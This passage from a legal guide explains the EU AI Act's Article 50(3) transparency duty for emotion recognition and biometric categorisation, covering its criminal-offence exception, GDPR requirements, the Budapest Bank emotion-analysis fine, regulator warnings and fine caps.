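A deployer does not have to tell people about a system that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating criminal offences, as long as there are appropriate safeguards for other people's rights and the use complies with EU law. Without this exception, police would have to inform everyone in a recording before searching it, which might warn the person they were looking for.

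#### "Permitted", not "authorised"

The other paragraphs of Article 50 have similar exceptions, but they refer to systems or uses "authorised by law", while paragraph 3 uses "permitted by law". In the European Commission's view, the other paragraphs therefore require a law that explicitly authorises use without transparency, whereas Article 50(3) requires only that the rules on law enforcement powers allow the authorities to use such systems without informing people.

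The difference is smaller than the wording suggests, because the Commission does not require the law to name a particular AI system under any of these paragraphs. But the law must specify the purposes and circumstances of the use and provide safeguards, so "permitted" must mean more than "not prohibited". Otherwise, anyone could avoid giving notice by claiming to fight crime.

Paragraph 3 also leaves out the word "prosecute", which appears in the other three exceptions. Summaries often miss this difference. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026), a law-firm briefing, describes the Article 50(3) exception as covering systems "authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute" offences. The non-binding summary above the European Commission's online text of Article 50 also does not distinguish between the exceptions. The guidelines use the correct wording but do not explain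 it.

Read literally, the exception would not cover a prosecutor who used emotion recognition on a recorded interview only to prepare for trial. In countries where prosecutors lead investigations, the same prosecutor could rely on it during the investigation. It may be hard to tell where investigation ends and trial preparation begins, but a prosecution service should not assume that the omission of "prosecute" makes no difference.

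#### Which public bodies can rely on it

The European Commission says that national and EU public authorities other than the police can also rely on the exceptions in Article 50 if the law allows them to use the system against crime. This could include a customs or tax authority investigating fraud. The position is less certain for Article 50(3). The Commission makes the point about interactive and generative systems and then extends it to Article 50(3), but its explanation of "permitted" refers only to the powers of law enforcement authorities. A tax office would therefore be wise to identify the exact legal power it is using.

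If a system has two uses, each has to qualify for the exception separately. Suppose a railway company and the police use the same software on the same station cameras. The police may be able to search for a robbery suspect without a notice, but the railway company still has to put up a sign if it sorts passengers by age to plan its advertising. The sign can describe the company's use without revealing anything about the investigation.

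#### A police search and a shop's theft prevention

A witness to a crime describes a thin woman in her mid-thirties with dark hair and brown eyes, and the police use software to find people in the footage who match. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* treats this as biometric categorisation because the software sorts people by bodily traits without identifying them. The search also sorts every bystander in the footage. Article 50(3) does not require the police to inform any of them if national law permits the search and provides safeguards.

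Suppose a shop installs cameras that judge from customers' faces and posture whether they intend to steal. The shop wants to prevent crime, but it is not a public authority and has no law enforcement powers. The system infers intentions from biometric data, so it counts as emotion recognition and the shop must inform its customers. Software that only detects whether a product goes into a basket or a bag needs no notice under Article 50(3), because the draft guidelines treat it as object recognition without biometric data.

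If the shop hands its footage to the police and they analyse it, the police are the deployer and can rely on the exception. The shop cannot use the exception for its own daily monitoring just because it sometimes gives them footage.

#### Criticism of the exception

Most of the published criticism concerns the Act's law enforcement exceptions in general. Computer Weekly reports the complaint that police and migration authorities will not have to reveal whether they use risky AI. Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?* covers an opinion piece by an anonymous, self-described EU civil servant, who warned that these authorities could still use emotion recognition. The writer pointed to iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded lie-detection project.

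For migration, the exception in Article 50(3) is narrower than these critics may fear, because deciding whether a traveller may enter a country is not the same as investigating a criminal offence. A border authority that used a lie detector for ordinary entry decisions would have to tell travellers, although it might not have to if it were investigating people smuggling.

In Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions*, Irina Orssich of the EU's AI Office answers similar criticism by saying that countries can adopt stricter rules. Article 50(6) supports this, because it allows other transparency duties in national law. But stricter rules only help people in the countries that adopt them.

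The need for secrecy is a good argument for the exception when police are looking for a particular suspect. That argument is much weaker for routine prevention, such as body cameras that assess whether people are about to become violent. A visible label on the officer's uniform would be unlikely to harm an investigation, yet the exception could cover that use too. Article 50(3) also doesn't require the police to inform people once secrecy is no longer necessary. For high-risk systems, Article 26(11) refers to the information duties in Article 13 of the police data protection directive, so people may still learn something that way.

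## Processing the data lawfully, and what a breach can cost

Customers who have read the sign at the shop's door know that a camera will estimate their age, but data protection law determines whether the shop may do this. That law has its own authorities and fines.

### Which law applies, and whether Article 50(3) adds to it

The GDPR covers companies and most public bodies, and the very similar Regulation 2018/1725 covers EU institutions. Police come under the national laws that implement Directive 2016/680, but only when they deal with criminal offences or threats to public security. A police force that measured visitors' satisfaction at its front desk would therefore come under the GDPR.

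Article 50(3) requires deployers to comply with these laws, but this adds no new data protection duty, because Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves EU data protection law intact. If unlawful processing also breaches Article 50(3), though, an AI Act authority could fine a deployer that properly informed people but had no legal basis for the analysis. However, the penalty clause, Article 99(4), covers "transparency obligations" under Article 50, and having a legal basis is not a matter of transparency. The European Commission also describes the obligation in Article 50(3) only as a duty to inform. An AI Act fine only for a data protection breach therefore looks unlikely, though the text does not rule it out.

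The exception for criminal offences lifts "this obligation", although the preceding sentence imposes two, to inform people and to process their data lawfully. The Commission reads the exception as lifting only the duty to inform. Police would gain little from a wider reading, because their national data protection rules bind them regardless of Article 50(3).

Under the GDPR, most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The deployer is usually the controller, and the vendor is usually a processor acting on the deployer's instructions. A vendor that keeps customers' calls to train its own models is a controller for that purpose and needs its own legal basis.

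### Consent or legitimate interests

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases. Most companies using these systems will be choosing between consent and legitimate interests.

Consent must be free, specific and informed, and people must give it by a clear action and be able to withdraw it easily. A call centre can meet these conditions. Its menu can ask callers to press a key if they accept voice analysis, and those who decline can have the same service without it. The shop can't get valid consent at an open door, because walking past a sign is not a clear act of agreement.

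A company can rely on legitimate interests only if its aim is lawful, the processing is necessary for that aim, and people's own interests and rights do not outweigh the company's interest. Getting angry callers to a supervisor quickly is a lawful aim. Necessity is harder to show, because an agent can hear that a customer is angry and pass the call to a supervisor. The call centre would need evidence that the software catches calls its agents miss. The shop has a weaker case, since it could choose advertisements by time of day and few customers expect a shop to analyse their faces for advertising.

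Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests when they carry out their official tasks. They normally need a task that the law gives them.

A legal duty can also be a basis, if the processing is necessary to fulfil it. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, includes a duty to protect minors. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, accepts in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that this duty can justify processing, provided that the platform shows it to be necessary and proportionate. But platforms should not permanently store a user's estimated age or age range because of that duty alone. The shop is not an online platform, but it too has no reason to keep an age estimate once the advertisement has played.

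### When the data count as sensitive

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing "special categories" of data unless one of its exceptions applies. Biometric data count as a special category only when the controller uses them to identify someone uniquely. A system can therefore use what the AI Act defines as biometric data and still fall outside Article 9.

| Provision | What it requires | The shop's age-estimating camera |
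|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(34) | Personal data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics | Meets the definition |
| GDPR, Article 4(14) | The same, and the data must allow or confirm the person's unique identification | Depends on whether the data that the software extracts could single out one face |
| GDPR, Article 9(1) | Biometric data that the controller processes in order to identify someone uniquely | Does not meet it, because the shop only sorts faces by age |

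The camera would come under Article 9 if the shop also used it to recognise returning customers. Article 9 can also apply because of what the results reveal, since it covers data about health, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. A score for depression reveals something about a caller's health, while a score for anger on one call probably doesn't. The mood-tracking watch is a harder case, because months of low moods may reveal depression even if the software never labels it. The Court of Justice held in 2022, in case C-184/20, that Article 9 also protects data that reveal sensitive information only indirectly. The company behind the watch should therefore consider what its stored results reveal over time, as well as the label on each one.

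If Article 9 applies, a legitimate interest is not enough. For a commercial deployer, explicit consent is usually the only realistic exception.

### What the GDPR adds to the notice

| Information | Article 50(3) | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| That the system is in operation | Yes | Not in those words, though an honest statement of purpose will usually reveal it |
| The controller's identity and contact details | No | Yes |
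| The purpose, the legal basis and any legitimate interest | No | Yes |
| Who receives the data, and any transfer to a country outside the EU | No | Yes |
| How long the controller keeps the data | No | Yes |
| The person's rights, including the right to complain to an authority | No | Yes |
| The logic and consequences of fully automated decisions with serious effects | No | Yes |
| The types of data and where they came from | No | Only if the controller got them from someone else |

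Article 13 of the GDPR applies when a controller collects data from the person, for example with a camera or microphone, and Article 14 applies when the data come from elsewhere. Under Article 13, the controller must inform the person when it obtains the data. The EDPB stresses this timing for online advertising, where a notice under the DSA may come only after the processing has begun.

The shop should add to its sign its name, the purpose of the processing and the right to object. The rest can go behind the code. Article 21(4) of the GDPR requires controllers to point out the right to object explicitly and separately from other information, so mentioning it only deep in a privacy policy is not enough.

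The GDPR is clearer than the AI Act about recordings analysed later. Under its Article 13(3), a controller must tell people before using their data for a new purpose. Article 6(4) also requires the new purpose to be compatible with the original one, unless people have consented or a specific law allows the new use. Choosing advertisements has little to do with preventing theft, so the shop would struggle to justify estimating ages from its January security footage even if it could contact everyone in it. The shop also cannot rely on Article 14's exemption for disproportionate effort, because it filmed these people itself and so comes under Article 13, which has no such exemption.

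### The impact assessment and the right to object

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Large-scale, systematic monitoring of places open to the public always needs one, and a call centre that scores emotions should assume it needs one too. The assessment has to explain why the processing is necessary, what could go wrong and what the controller will do about it. The call centre's assessment should include how often the software mistakes a loud voice or an unfamiliar accent for anger. If the risk remains high, the controller must consult its data protection authority before starting the processing.

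From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will also require some deployers of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies and private companies providing public services, to assess the effects on fundamental rights. In *A view from Brussels*, Isabelle Roccia of the privacy association IAPP reports an EDPB official's view that organisations that need this assessment will most likely need a data protection assessment too, but that those that need a data protection assessment won't always need the other. Roccia writes that future guidelines could let deployers combine the two in one document.

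People can object to processing based on legitimate interests or a public task. The controller must then stop, unless it has compelling grounds that override the person's interests. If the processing is for direct marketing, it must always stop. A call centre can let customers object through a menu option and record the objection on their account. The shop would need an entrance without a camera, or some other way for customers to avoid the analysis.

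### The Budapest Bank decision

On 8 February 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority fined Budapest Bank for analysing the emotions of customers who phoned it. The authority's summary appears in the EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The bank recorded every customer service call. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated each customer's emotional state. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees chose whom to call back. The bank kept the results with the recordings for 45 days.

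The bank did not tell customers about the analysis and had no technical way to let them object, and it knew this when it planned the system. It had written an impact assessment, which recognised the high risk, and an assessment of its legitimate interests. But the authority found that neither reduced the risk, because the safeguards existed only on paper.

The authority found that the bank had broken the rules on legal basis, purpose limitation, information, the right to object and data protection by design. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions unless it could do so lawfully, and fined it 250 million forints, about €650,000. The investigation covered May 2018 to September 2021, according to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022). In a 2025 survey, the law firm CMS still listed the fine as Hungary's highest under the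 GDPR.

An Article 50(3) notice would have told customers about the analysis, but the bank would still have lacked a legal basis for it and a way for customers to object. CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine* reports that the bank also used the results to rate the quality of its staff's work. If the software had scored the employees' voices as well as the customers', the AI Act's workplace ban would now apply.

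### Two warnings from 2025

On 11 July 2025 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, published its position on cameras that estimate customers' ages in tobacco shops. The cameras show the seller a green or red light, depending on whether the customer appears to be over a set age of 18 or 21, according to PPC Land's *French data watchdog rejects AI age cameras in tobacco shops*. The suppliers stressed that the devices do not store images or send them elsewhere.

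The CNIL still considered the cameras unnecessary and disproportionate, as Lewis Silkin's *Surveillance or safeguard* (2025) explains. The cameras only estimate age, so the seller still has to check it another way. They also scan everyone, including adults buying a newspaper, and leave customers no real way to object.

The first of these arguments applies less well to the shop's advertising screen, because a wrong guess about age only produces a badly chosen advertisement. The objection to scanning everyone still applies, and the shop has no legal duty to check age that might justify the scanning. The tobacco vending machine has no seller to look at an identity card, but the machine could read the card. A deployer in France would need a good answer to the CNIL's objections before installing either system. The CNIL's position does not bind authorities in other countries, and they may disagree.

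Four days later, the Dutch data protection authority called emotion recognition "dubious and risky". According to MLex's *Using AI for emotion recognition is ‘risky,’ Dutch privacy regulator warns* (2025), it was concerned about the technology's use in customer service, smartwatches and language models, and about disputed assumptions on how people express emotions. The warning was general and did not declare any particular product unlawful. It still matters for a call centre's assessment, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and the authority doubts that these systems can measure what they are meant to measure.

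### Guidance and amendments still to come

The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together, but no draft appears to have come out by early December 2026. Andrews reported in *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says* that in late 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, expected the guidelines by early 2026. In June 2026, Roccia wrote that a first draft "could come soon" and that the final text might follow by the end of the year.

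A separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR. Fazlioglu's *Mapping the Interplays with the GDPR* (2026) reports that it was still going through the legislative process in late October 2026. The conference slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* describe the proposal as including an exemption for "residual" special category data in the development and operation of AI. The exemption would help a developer whose training data happen to contain some health information, but it should not help a deployer whose system is designed to infer health, because those data are not residual. Until legislators adopt the proposal, deployers must comply with the current GDPR.

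### Who enforces the rules

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 50(3) against most deployers, and the European Data Protection Supervisor enforces it against EU institutions. The European Commission limits its AI Office's role to cases in which one company provides both a general-purpose AI model and the system built on it, and also deploys that system. This could include a model developer that runs its own voice companion and infers users' emotions from their voices.

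Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, even if the system never analysed them. The Act requires the authority to take complaints into account, but does not entitle the complainant to a decision. The authority can also act on its own initiative.

The GDPR gives the people concerned more rights than the AI Act does. A data protection authority must investigate their complaint as far as appropriate and tell them the outcome, and they can go to court if it does not deal with the complaint. They can also claim compensation for damage. A customer who finds an unannounced age camera therefore has good reason to complain to both the data protection authority and the authority that enforces the AI Act, and to include the date, the place and a photograph of the entrance.

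Market surveillance and data protection authorities can act in parallel. A market surveillance authority that sets a fine must take into account any fine another authority has already imposed for the same conduct. Data protection authorities can also order a controller to stop processing the data, which may cost it more than a fine. In September 2026 the EDPB adopted guidelines on when data protection authorities should impose fines and when they should use their other powers.

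### How high the fines can go

The maximum fine for breaching Article 50(3) is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), the lower of the two applies. SMEs are broadly firms with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million.

For a retailer with a turnover of €2 billion, the cap is 3% of turnover, or €60 million, because that is more than €15 million. For a small call centre with a turnover of €8 million, the lower figure applies, so the cap is 3%, or €240,000.

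The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned use, with a lower cap for SMEs. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover for processing data without a legal basis or failing to inform people, but has no lower cap for SMEs.

| Deployer | No notice under Article 50(3) | Banned use | No legal basis under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer, turnover €2 billion | €60 million | €140 million | €80 million |
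| Small call centre, turnover €8 million | €240,000 | €560,000 | €20 million |

The GDPR's cap for the small call centre is more than 80 times the AI Act's cap for a missing notice. Fines must be proportionate, so no authority could lawfully fine it anything like €20 million, but the GDPR is still the larger risk for a small deployer. The AI Act's cap also rises sharply when a company is too large to count as an SME. For a missing notice, the cap is €1.5 million for an SME with a turnover of €50 million, but €15 million for a slightly larger company that is not an SME.

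EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000 for breaching Article 50. Each member state decides whether authorities can fine its own public bodies, so a city museum may face no fine in some countries.

Actual fines depend on factors such as how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was intentional, and how much the deployer cooperated. Budapest Bank's breaches were serious and lasted for years, but it paid about a thirtieth of the €20 million that the GDPR allows regardless of a company's turnover.

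### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, there was no publicly reported fine under Article 50(3), and no widely reported investigation or complaint. Some complaints may be pending, since authorities rarely announce them. The duty had applied for only four months, whereas the Hungarian authority took about five months to reach its decision on Budapest Bank under a law that had been in force for years.
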